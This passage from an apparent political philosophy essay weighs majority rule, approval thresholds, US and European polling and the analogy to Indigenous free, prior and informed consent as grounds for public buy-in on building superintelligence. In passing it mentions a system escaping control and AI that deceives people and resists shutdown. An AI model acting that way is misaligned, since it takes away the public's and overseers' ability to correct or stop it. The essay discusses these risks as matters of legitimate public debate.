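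Neutrality is the condition campaigners would reject. Their Statement deliberately favours not building, and they would say that an option that might kill everyone should not be treated the same as keeping things as they are. May's theorem can't settle that disagreement, since he assumed neutrality and did not argue that every decision should be neutral. The theorem also covers only two options. With three or more, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so no option beats all the others.

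Another argument for majority rule starts from self-interest. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule people would choose if they did not yet know what their group would be voting on. They would want the proposals they supported to pass and the ones they opposed to fail. Rae argued that simple majority rule would give them the best chance of this, and Michael Taylor proved it in the same year, assuming that nobody is more likely than anyone else to support a proposal.

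A group of three shows why. Suppose each member supports half of all proposals, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a member gets her way in 75 per cent of votes, because both of the others disagree with her only a quarter of the time. If proposals need unanimous support, she always gets her way when she votes no, but when she votes yes she gets it only if both of the others agree, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average falls to 62.5 per cent. The same reasoning applies to larger groups, because majority rule always satisfies the larger side, and a voter picked at random is more likely to be on it.

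### When the losers have less reason to accept the result

Rae and Taylor counted how often people get their way, without asking how much each decision matters to them. Suppose a measure would give 60 people 1 unit of benefit each and take 2 units from each of the other 40. It passes 60 to 40. The winners gain 60 units and the losers lose 80, so the group is 20 units worse off.

If the units were money, the 40 could pay each of the 60 people 1.2 units to vote no. This would cost the 40 people 1.8 units each, and everyone would do better than if the measure passed. People can't make that bargain when they stand to lose their lives or their way of life. It also doesn't help much if different people win and lose from one vote to the next. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40 per cent chance of losing 2 loses 0.2 units per vote on average, even if everyone faces the same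 odds. Majority rule is therefore much easier to defend when people's stakes are roughly equal.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about how to advance everyone's interests and easily misjudge the interests of others, so the fair solution is to give each person an equal say. His argument depends on voters having roughly equal stakes, so it is weaker when a decision would ruin some of them and barely affect the rest.

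A second limit, for Christiano, concerns persistent minorities, groups that lose so regularly and on so many issues that their votes rarely affect outcomes. The majority may mean well, but it shapes their society according to its own ideas of what is good for them. Christiano concludes that democratic decisions have less authority over these groups, because their equal vote doesn't give them an equal say. The people of the valley would be in this position in the national parliament. Someone who loses a single vote on superintelligence but often wins on schools, taxes and foreign policy would not be part of a persistent minority.

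Majorities can also be wrong, and the losing side can usually accept this because it can campaign to reverse the decision. After a vote to raise a tax, the next parliament can lower it. A vote to build superintelligence might be impossible to undo if the system escaped control. A decision not to build is easier to undo because voters can approve it a year later, although the second vote would not help people who had died in the meantime of a disease the system might have cured. This difference is the best reason for giving up May's neutrality. Voters also seem to care about reversibility. In a June 2026 survey of Americans for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

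Finally, the people who will bear the consequences may have no vote. The political theorist Robert Goodin discusses this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Many democrats answer with the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. But whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends partly on who votes. Goodin therefore thinks the principle has to include everyone any possible outcome might affect, which in practice means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. If that is impossible, he suggests limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate them.

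Goodin's conclusion sounds much less strange for superintelligence than for local parking, because the harms that the signatories fear include human extinction. Under the all-affected principle, no national majority, including an American one, could authorise superintelligence on its own. Children and future generations would also have a claim, though they cannot vote. A critic could reply that only people who have to obey a state's laws should have a vote in making them. That would exclude Kenyans from an American referendum, but they would still face the same risk and have no means of refusing it.

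### How large the majority should be

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that 51 per cent has no special status. They ask what share of voters a rational person would want the rules to require for a decision, and answer by adding the harm she expects from decisions others make against her wishes to the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as the required share rises, and disappears under unanimity because she can refuse anything harmful. The time and effort increase with the required share, steeply so near unanimity, when each remaining holdout can demand large concessions in return for agreeing.

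The best rule is the one with the lowest total. In this made-up example, a grave decision threatens five times as much harm as an ordinary one, while agreement costs the same to reach:

| Share who must agree | Expected harm, ordinary decision | Expected harm, grave decision | Cost of reaching agreement | Total, ordinary decision | Total, grave decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 12 | 60 | 5 | 17 | 65 |
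| 67% | 8 | 40 | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The least burdensome rule is a bare majority for the ordinary decision and 80 per cent for the grave one. If the grave decision threatened twenty times the ordinary harm, the least burdensome rule would be unanimity. Irreversibility has a similar effect, because a harm that nobody can undo lasts longer and does more damage in total.

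Buchanan and Tullock also consider the opposite extreme, a rule under which any one person can commit the whole group. Expected harm is highest under this rule because nobody else has to agree. A company that builds superintelligence on its own authority is close to that extreme, so on their account even requiring 51 per cent approval could be a large improvement.

Taken to its limit, the same reasoning would require the consent of all eight billion people, and one refusal could stop the project. People may also bargain harder when the stakes are higher, so the time and effort needed to reach agreement would not stay fixed as they do in the table. Rae raised a deeper objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), which is that people can also suffer because the group fails to act. A refusal would harm a patient whom superintelligence might have saved, and a rule that makes action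 difficult does not protect her.

A high threshold also favours the status quo, and American law does not currently forbid companies from building superintelligence. If a ban needed two-thirds support in a referendum, 64 per cent would not be enough to pass it, and companies could keep building with the support of the other 36 per cent. The argument for a large majority therefore supports the campaigners only if the threshold applies to building superintelligence rather than to banning it.

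### What the polls have found

The 64 per cent figure comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute commissioned for the Statement's launch. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI means systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that its supporters expected enormous benefits and its critics extreme risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought such AI should never exist or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible, which the institute counts as support for the status quo.

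The 64 per cent whom campaigners count as supporters of their prohibition chose an answer close to it, but that answer made safety the only condition for going ahead and left out public approval. The 5 per cent also understates the other side. In its full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) puts 16 per cent in a "bought in" group, which also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claims in Hardin that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes the undecided and people who are content with business as usual.

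Pollsters asked more Americans about bans and pauses in 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll on the bill, and Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, covers a newer Bryson Gillette survey. Public First ran the widest comparison, a poll for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. A Ukrainian article, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, gives that poll's method and range of results.

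| Source | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards? | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
| Common Dreams | More than 1,300 US likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
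| *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* | More than 2,000 people in each of six countries, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 45–51%, continue 31–40% |
| Mousicos | 1,000 US registered voters, end of September 2026 | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | Oppose 58% |

The AI Policy Institute's results show how much a majority can depend on the alternatives. Most voters chose a ban over no regulation, but most rejected the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. These preferences did not form a cycle, a possibility May's theorem leaves out, because standards beat both other options. The ban on offer covered anything more powerful than today's systems, so voters did not reject a ban on superintelligence specifically. In the same sample, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not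 build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That figure is probably a little high, since people tend to agree with statements presented without a counterargument.

The bill in the Data for Progress poll goes further than the Statement, because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Even so, 63 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats supported it. The question combined the ban with a pause on other advanced AI, so we can't tell from the result how popular either would be alone.

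Polls also find majorities concerned about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly". In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow". The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, completed on 20 September, in which 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents across five national polls were worried about speed or favoured slowing down.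 But people who want slower progress may still want AI development to continue. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Outside the United States the evidence is thinner. In the Politico poll, support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51 per cent, and lowest in Germany, at 45 per cent, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). The margin of error is about two points, so even the British figure may not be a majority. Many people had no view. In the American part of the poll, 22 per cent did not know, while 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent supported continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

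All six countries are wealthy and Western, and they contain less than a tenth of the world's people. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll of 37 countries that found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. People can like the AI they have and still oppose superintelligence, so Gallup's result does not contradict the other polls. But it does make it risky to assume that most people worldwide share the American majority's view.

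The polls also leave it unclear how the public would want to give its approval. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey that supports its title. But when Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest. People might want a say and use it to hand the decision to experts.

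### Who is in the minority now

People who want superintelligence are currently the minority, at least in the United States. Two-thirds of the "bought in" group in the 2025 survey were men, 22 per cent worked in technology, and 42 per cent used AI tools every day. They were also younger than average, with 39 per cent aged 18 to 34. Other polls suggest the opposite age pattern. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, although it asked about AI in general.

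Supporters were more likely to say they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI. But respondents who scored well on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can do were less willing to build superhuman AI. Of these, 72 per cent wanted it never built or not built until it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. This is some evidence that a better-informed public would not be easier to persuade. However, respondents got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so the test may partly have measured how closely they follow warnings about AI.

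These supporters don't look like a persistent minority. Almost half of them are Republicans, whose party holds the presidency, and Donald Trump favours fast development. They also can't easily claim to have more at stake. In October 2026, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 17 per cent of Americans thought AI extremely bad for society and only 2 per cent extremely good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A ban would cost developers a great deal of money, but a later majority could lift it. So far these supporters are getting their way, because companies can keep working towards superintelligence without anyone's permission. Applying majority rule today would restrain the developers, and people who refuse superintelligence would need no protection beyond their votes.

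Public opinion could change. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo recalls, in the exchange that thezvi reproduces, that people there talked about needing to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities) so that the public would let them build it. A scientific consensus on safety might be more persuasive than any advertisement. The 64 per cent in the 2025 survey includes 34 per cent of American adults who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and controllable. If they all joined the existing supporters, half of American adults would be in favour, and the ambiguous group could bring the total to 66 per cent.

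The other 30 per cent, about 80 million American adults, said that nobody should ever build it, and proof of safety would not meet their objection. If the rest of the country then voted to build it, this minority would be outvoted on a decision that might be irreversible. They would need a reason to accept the result, but the case for majority rule is weakest for decisions of that kind.

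## Does the appeal to Indigenous consent misread it?

People who lost a national vote on superintelligence might look to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) for protection. Campaigners could also cite it well before any vote, while the polls still favour them. They could argue that if 4,000 people in a valley may refuse a dam, a whole country should be able to refuse something that might kill everyone in it. The obvious objection is that Indigenous peoples need this right partly because national majorities approve projects those peoples have refused, which makes FPIC a strange authority to cite for a rule that requires a national majority's approval.

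### An argument without an author

No campaigner appears to have proposed FPIC as the model for a whole society's consent to advanced AI, so both the appeal and the objection are reconstructions. The published complaints are more general. The technology critic Tristan Harris, whom Steven Boykey Sidley quotes in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, objects that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Sidley wants a public vote, though he admits he has no idea what question would be on the ballot paper. A petition called *We Did Not Consent* demands a halt to artificial general intelligence until humanity agrees to it.

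Writers who borrow a model of consent for AI tend to take it from medicine or engineering. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, starts from research participants, who learn a study's aims and risks and can nearly always withdraw. The campaign group Ekō makes the same comparison on its page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, accusing AI billionaires of "treating the entire world as a laboratory". TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) takes its title phrase from engineering ethics. It notes that patients sign a form before an operation, while the public signs nothing before engineers release a technology that might kill people.

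The closest thing to an appeal to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a list of precedents in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024). One is the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources under which users of traditional knowledge need the prior informed consent of the Indigenous peoples and local communities who hold it. Another is an Indian land acquisition law under which the village assembly must consent before anyone acquires land in Scheduled Areas, which have large tribal populations. When the state acquires land for private companies, 80 per cent of the affected families must consent. The paper uses these examples to show how participation can work, and does not propose that a whole society should consent to advanced AI. The Indian rules would be an awkward precedent for a national vote because they require consent only from the people who stand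 to lose their land.

### The charge

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. FPIC exists to protect distinct peoples from decisions that a national majority makes, or that others make for it.
2. The demand for public buy-in treats a majority's approval as enough.
3. Nobody can support a rule by citing a norm whose purpose the rule defeats.
4. Campaigners therefore cannot support the demand for public buy-in by citing FPIC.

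The dam example shows why this charge is serious. The referendum would count as public buy-in under many definitions, even though every voter in the valley voted no. Anyone who cited FPIC to support that referendum would be using the valley's own right to consent to justify overriding its refusal.

### The public in the place of the people

FPIC restrains companies and officials as well as national majorities. *Extractive Industries and Indigenous Peoples* (Anaya, 2013) describes the usual arrangement for mines and oil wells on Indigenous land, in which an outside company controls the operation and takes the profits with the state's backing. The people who live there get jobs or community projects at best, and these are usually worth little compared with what the company earns. Anaya describes consent as a safeguard for all the rights that "external actors" may affect. The threat in his account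 comes mainly from companies and the officials who license them, and a project of this kind can go ahead without most voters hearing of it.

This suggests a rival reading, in which FPIC protects the people who must live with a project from powerful outsiders who want to carry it out. The public could then be compared to the Indigenous people and the AI developers to the mining company.

| | A mine on Indigenous land | Superintelligence |
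|---|---|---|
| Who proposes it and expects to profit | An outside company | A few AI developers |
| Who bears the risk | The people who live there | Nearly everyone |
| What the proposer offers | Jobs and community projects | Medical cures, economic growth |
| What the government does | Often claims the minerals, then licenses the mine | Allows development to continue |
| Who can say yes or no | The people's own institutions | Voters or a parliament in each country, but nobody for humanity |
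| Earlier wrongs | Loss of land and self-government | None that the whole public shares |

The developers fit the company's role quite well. Anaya says a mining company should check for itself whether mining without the Indigenous people's consent would meet international standards, and if not, it should stay away even though the state has authorised the mine. A developer who answered public opposition by pointing out that no law forbids superintelligence would be making the same argument that Anaya rejects from mining companies.

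The comparison fits the government's role less well. To the people of the valley, who have almost no influence on its elections, the state is another outside power. A majority of the American public, by contrast, can elect a government that will ban superintelligence. This may be difficult, because the developers are rich and elections are decided on many issues. But the majority needs the state to act for it more than it needs a right against the state.

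Indigenous peoples also have a different history from American voters. Anaya thinks Indigenous peoples should have priority over outside companies when they want to extract resources from their own territories, because they were there first, have cared for the land for generations, and often have claims to it that states have left unresolved. American voters cannot make a similar case about the future that superintelligence threatens. They may fear that developers will take their livelihoods, but a feared loss does not give them the claim to redress that a people has after losing its land.

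Self-determination is harder to assess. The whole population of an independent country is generally regarded as a people in international law, so Americans have this right too. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) adapts the right to the particular history of Indigenous peoples, as the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples explained in its study for the UN Human Rights Council. A national public that wants to refuse superintelligence can therefore appeal to self-determination directly, without needing the version that lawyers developed for peoples who live inside another people's state.

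The comparison works better for a country without leading AI developers. Kenyans have no vote in American elections, so a Californian company and the government behind it are both outsiders to them, as companies and states are to many Indigenous peoples. Kenya also has a colonial past. But unlike the people of the valley, Kenyans have their own state, which can object on their behalf.

Humanity has no institution that represents everyone and can negotiate for them. Anaya expects an Indigenous people to negotiate terms as well as answer yes or no, so somebody has to bargain for it, sign an agreement with the company and complain if the company breaks it. A survey of all eight billion people could show what they think, but it could not do any of those things. The UN General Assembly could negotiate, but its members represent governments, some of which their citizens did not choose.

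The claim that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) protects peoples from national majorities is therefore incomplete, because FPIC also protects them from companies and states. The rival reading is also incomplete, because it explains why those who bear a risk should have a say but not why the decision should be theirs alone. Under FPIC, the decision is theirs alone because they are a people with a right to govern themselves. A national public can meet that condition without relying on FPIC, but humanity currently cannot meet it at all.

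### Necessary approval and sufficient approval

The charge also assumes that campaigners treat a majority's approval as enough to lift the ban. The Future of Life Institute's Statement requires that approval before the ban is lifted, but it does not oblige the government to lift the ban once the public approves.

The difference matters to an outvoted people. Suppose a country bans any dam that a national referendum has not approved. The people whose valley would be flooded keep their own right to refuse, and taxpayers who think the dam is too expensive may also vote it down. The valley's people would lose that right if the law instead allowed any dam that won a referendum. Only this second kind of law would defeat the purpose of FPIC, and the Statement is worded like the first.

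Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) treat consent in the same way in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a mathematical study of how a society should derive collective consent from its members' attitudes. In their model, consent only removes options that nobody could defend, and somebody decides later which of the remaining options to carry out. They give three reasons for removing an option: too few people accept it, it burdens some minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

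Public buy-in deals with the number of people who accept an option. Dong and colleagues prove that a fixed approval threshold, such as two-thirds, is the only kind of rule that meets four conditions:

- It judges each option without reference to the others.
- It ignores which voter holds which view.
- It treats two options alike if every voter values them equally.
- It never withdraws consent from an option because one more person has come to accept it.

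These conditions are attractive, and a government that wanted to measure "strong" support would probably choose a rule of this kind, but the rule cannot show who is in the minority or how much they object. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 voters, and 700 in each accept a plan to build superintelligence. In the first country, the other 300 object mildly and for different reasons. Some want a public laboratory to build it, some would rather wait five years, and some dislike the company's owner. In the second, the 300 all belong to one religious community and consider the plan the worst option because they expect it to destroy their way of life. The approval score is 700 in both countries, so any threshold gives the same result for both.

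A higher threshold would not solve this problem. A 75 per cent requirement would stop the plan in both countries, including the one where hardly anyone minded much. Even under that requirement, the plan would pass if the religious community had 200 members instead of 300 and everyone else accepted it. Dong and colleagues therefore treat protecting minorities as a separate principle that needs its own rule.

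Once the Statement's conditions are met, the people who still refuse are protected only by their constitution and other laws, though they can campaign for the government to keep the ban. They can argue that the conditions are necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, though this may not help them much. A parent who tells a child that there will be no dessert until she finishes her vegetables has not promised her dessert, but the child will expect it once she finishes and feel cheated if she gets none. Supporters of superintelligence would feel the same way if scientists were satisfied, 70 per cent of the public approved and the government still kept the ban. Many of the campaigners who asked for those conditions would find it awkward to ask for another.

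The charge is therefore wrong about what campaigners have asked for, but it could become true of how people use their demand. Campaigners could reduce that risk by saying now that strong buy-in would not settle what the majority owes to those who refuse. They could say this easily while most people are on their side, but if they waited until they had lost, they would seem to be changing the rules.

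### Borrowing the procedure

It seems right that a norm can't be used to support a rule that defeats the norm's purpose. But people can still borrow part of a norm for a different purpose. For example, a film studio could copy a hospital's informed consent rules to help a stunt performer understand the dangers of a scene, without treating the performer as a patient. Similarly, campaigners could insist that public approval of superintelligence be free, prior and informed without claiming that the public has the rights of an Indigenous people.

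The borrowed standards would be demanding. Anaya says that, to keep consent free, states should not make schools, health care or other basic services conditional on accepting a mine, and neither states nor companies should manipulate or intimidate a people's leaders. He also says that if a people clearly opposes a project and declines to discuss it, states and companies should stop insisting on consultations and accept that it has withheld consent. Under these standards, a government that wanted to build superintelligence could argue that the new wealth could pay for better pensions, but could not threaten to cut pensions if voters refused. The standards would also count against holding repeated referendums until voters gave in.

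Anaya found that states often break the requirement that consent be prior. Some award exploration licences before consulting anyone, and their long-term plans commit them to projects before the people affected hear of them. A vote on superintelligence could also come too late. Once a company has built the data centres, hired the researchers and trained most of the system, its investors and its government will have strong reasons to continue. A vote is prior only if refusal is still practical. This supports the order the Statement proposes, a ban first and the public's decision later, and is probably the most useful thing campaigners could take from FPIC.

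Online consent can easily become a formality. Kyi and colleagues cite several studies in which notices asking people to accept data collection left them neither informed nor in control. Many people respond with resignation or cynicism. Kane writes that most people don't read the terms and conditions of the apps they use. If a majority approved building superintelligence with as little attention, its consent would also be a formality.

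However, the procedure of FPIC may be hard to separate from self-determination. Ward concludes that, for the affected communities, consultation over resources on Indigenous land is a way to exercise and express self-determination, not merely an administrative procedure. If so, copying only the procedure would leave out what matters more to the people it was made for.

Anaya gives a further reason for caution. He writes that consent is "not a free-standing device of legitimation", meaning that a people's agreement does not justify a project by itself. The agreement must be more than a yes to something others have already decided, and it cannot validate a deal that leaves the people worse off. Consent protects a people's rights only if it is free and informed and the terms are just. The valley's assembly might follow a sound procedure, understand every page of the engineering studies, and still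 agree to an unfairly low price because its members were poor and the company was the only bidder.

On Anaya's account, when an Indigenous people freely agrees to terms that protect its rights, its consent creates only a presumption that the project doesn't infringe those rights. The state no longer bears the burden of proof, but the people could still bring evidence that the project had wronged it.

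Public approval of superintelligence could reasonably have the same effect for those who gave it. If 70 per cent of a well-informed electorate freely voted yes on fair terms, there would be good reason to presume that the project did not wrong those voters, but their votes would not support that presumption about the other 30 per cent. A developer who presented the result as the consent of the whole public would be making the mistake that the charge describes. Campaigners have so far used the demand for consent to try to stop developers, so the charge applies better to what developers might say after winning a vote than to what campaigners say now.

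### The risk of diluting the right

Even a careful comparison could harm Indigenous peoples if it changed how others understood FPIC. In 2006 the United States, Australia and New Zealand opposed the draft of UNDRIP. In a joint statement that Doyle quotes, they said there could be no absolute right to FPIC "applicable uniquely to Indigenous peoples". They and Canada voted against UNDRIP the following year, though all four later endorsed it.

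A government that still held this view could exploit a looser meaning of FPIC. If FPIC came to mean broad public support after an informed debate, the government could organise a thorough debate about the dam, win a referendum, and announce that the whole country had given free, prior and informed consent. The people of the valley would be counted as part of the public that consented, but would lose the right to give or refuse consent themselves.

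An Indigenous advocate who fears superintelligence as much as the campaigners do might still object to their using the name FPIC. Indigenous peoples spent more than twenty years negotiating UNDRIP with states, many of which resisted it. The SIRGE Coalition's guide *Securing Indigenous Peoples' Right to Self-determination*, whose introduction Buryat and Osage leaders signed, presents FPIC as part of Indigenous peoples' right to decide what happens to their land. The campaigners would be using the moral standing of that right for a cause on which nobody had consulted the people who hold it.

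It is hard to judge how much harm this would do, because nobody seems to have made the appeal yet. Campaigners could avoid most of the harm by calling what they want "public approval" and saying that FPIC belongs to Indigenous peoples. They would lose some rhetorical force, but their argument does not depend on the label.

### Communities in medical research

Research ethics may be a better source for the campaigners, since its concept of community consent does not depend on being Indigenous. Weijer and Emanuel (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, proposed matching protections to the characteristics of each community. Researchers would have to consult some communities and get their consent, would only have to consult others, and would owe the rest no added protection. A protection would apply only to communities with the characteristics that make it workable. For example,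 people who may one day have a cardiac arrest could not consent as a community, because nobody represents them. By the same test, a country with a working parliament could give or refuse consent to superintelligence, while humanity as a whole could at most be consulted.

Community consent does not usually replace the consent of individuals. *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, from western Kenya, treats community consent as permission to approach people, who then decide for themselves whether to take part. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* gathered opinions on storing tissue samples from people in a Nigerian town. Among those asked, 80 per cent of the researchers and three of the four community elders thought that individuals could make their own decisions regardless of what the local ruler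 said. One elder said that the ruler "does not give consent for the people".

A community's refusal has a much stronger effect than its approval. *The value of communities and their consent* (Al, 2021) defends community consent but acknowledges that leaders who withhold it may prevent willing members from taking part. If leaders give consent, each member can still decline. This is close to the role the Statement gives the public, whose refusal would stop superintelligence but whose approval would still leave some questions open.

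Nobody can opt out of superintelligence. Tests of new health policies raise a similar problem, because a policy may cover a whole district. *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* reports interviews with experts in Tanzania, Bangladesh and Germany. Most of the Tanzanians preferred individual consent and saw a referendum as a way to get it. The Bangladeshis were divided. Many of the Germans had doubts about a referendum, but thought that high personal risk would call for individual consent, or at least a community dialogue or survey. However, a referendum is not really individual consent, because the policy also applies to people who voted against it. Some experts in all three countries also used "consent" and "consultation" interchangeably.

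### Bystanders

People who refuse superintelligence would be in the position of bystanders to a medical experiment. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, discusses studies in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers with a disease that might spread to neighbours who have not consented. If the neighbours had the same right to refuse as the volunteers, any one of them could stop the study, even after first agreeing to it. The rule would also cover almost every other trial, since even a harmless one can make it harder for local people to park.

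Steel denies that people have a general right to refuse every risk. Suppose driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying in his flat slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour cannot both have a veto. He thinks the community should set the rules for such risks, and that in a democracy it already does so through its laws. On his view, researchers who obey the law of a legitimate democratic state therefore already have the community's permission.

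This is a problem for the campaigners, because if obeying the law amounts to public permission, American developers already have it. But Steel leaves states free to require more, and the campaigners are asking for a legal requirement for public approval. They could also reply that obeying American law does not give developers permission from people in other countries.

His examples also involve small risks. Under one expert report he cites, on proposed studies of the Zika virus, risks to bystanders who had not consented would be acceptable only if researchers could reduce those risks to near zero. In the podcast Daily Maverick quotes, Harris claims that the leaders of top AI laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 per cent. The claim is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but even a hundredth of that risk would mean 16 million expected deaths among eight billion people,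 which is not near zero. The Zika standard resembles the Statement's demand for a scientific consensus on safety, and it would protect the people who refuse even if the majority disagreed with them.

Steel accepts that a state sometimes cannot speak for a group within it, such as an ethnic minority in violent conflict with an authoritarian government. He wants to keep such exceptions narrow because every state has marginalised groups. If their existence cancelled a state's authority over medical research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, traffic and food safety. It is also unclear which group should decide instead. For example, French researchers tested whether an antibiotic could prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men, who had an obvious interest in the trial. But if the drug made bacteria more resistant, other sexually active people would suffer too, and Steel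 sees no natural place to stop short of including nearly everyone alive or yet to be born.

For groups that a state cannot represent, Steel suggests an analogy with an unconscious patient who has no relatives to speak for her. Doctors treat her if waiting would harm her and the choice depends little on her values. If she will soon wake up and the decision is a personal one, they wait. On this basis, Steel would allow a trial of cheap roof coatings that keep houses cool, even where no legitimate body could give permission, because hardly anyone wants to suffer from the heat. The decision to build superintelligence is much more like the one that should wait, because it depends on what people value in work, family, religion and self-government, and they disagree about whether delay would be harmful.

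### The appeal that remains

Campaigners could defend the view that outsiders who expect to profit from a dangerous project should not commit others to it before those people have had a real chance to refuse. FPIC, they could add, is an established rule that makes companies wait for an answer, and its standards describe a fair way of asking. A national public can base its claim to the same chance to refuse on its own self-determination and the ordinary authority of democratic government.

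This argument supports giving the public a power to refuse, but it does not make the public's approval FPIC or let a majority consent for a people that has its own right of consent. If building superintelligence would take water from the valley or otherwise affect its people's rights, the government would have to seek their consent separately, even if the rest of the country had already approved.

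## Indigenous peoples' own consent claims over AI

If a company wanted to use the valley's river to cool computers training a superintelligence, the people there could refuse for the same reasons they could refuse the dam. Some Indigenous peoples already face choices like this. In 2026 they took claims about AI to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and to the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. The claims concern land, water and knowledge that belong to particular peoples, so free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) applies directly, without any need to compare the public to an Indigenous people.

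### Land, water and minerals

Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo campaigner from Chad and former chair of the Permanent Forum, wrote a study of AI for its April 2026 session. She connects data centres' demand for energy, water and critical minerals with land-grabbing, overuse of water and damage to land. She told reporters that this demand has in some cases displaced communities, according to an article carried by Grist, an American environmental magazine. UNDRIP forbids displacing Indigenous communities without their consent.

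The Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva in July. Maren Storslett of the Sami Parliament in Norway told it that large data centres were already putting pressure on Sami territory. According to the United Nations transcript, she added that mining for these centres threatens Indigenous land, on top of the extraction already going on there.

An ordinary data centre draws about 10 to 25 megawatts of power, while one built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more, as much as 100,000 households use. Grist, reporting on the July session, also cites an estimate that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 800 billion. Because most of this water is used to generate electricity, the people who lose it may live beside a power station far from the data centre, where no developer would think to ask for their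 consent.

In Brazil, the Anacé people filed a complaint with federal authorities in 2025, asking them to cancel a $10 billion data centre for TikTok on Anacé land. Their leaders say the project violated their right to consultation. One of them, Roberto Anacé, says it has also separated relatives and caused fights. By the July session, the case had made no progress. In Santiago, Chile, Indigenous peoples, other residents and trade unions had more success opposing a Google data centre. An environmental tribunal suspended construction in 2024 because nobody had properly considered the environmental impact. Anyone in the city could have objected on that ground, so the victory did not depend on Indigenous consent.

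Some peoples can use their own powers of government to act without going to court. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums on data centres.

### Languages and knowledge

The other group of claims concerns training data. A joint statement to the July session, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), accuses governments, academics and companies of building datasets from Indigenous languages and knowledge without consent. The caucus argues that clicking a box does not count as consent, because many people in its communities may not have read or understood the terms. Its more basic objection is that the knowledge is collective, so each people has to decide about it under its own customary law.

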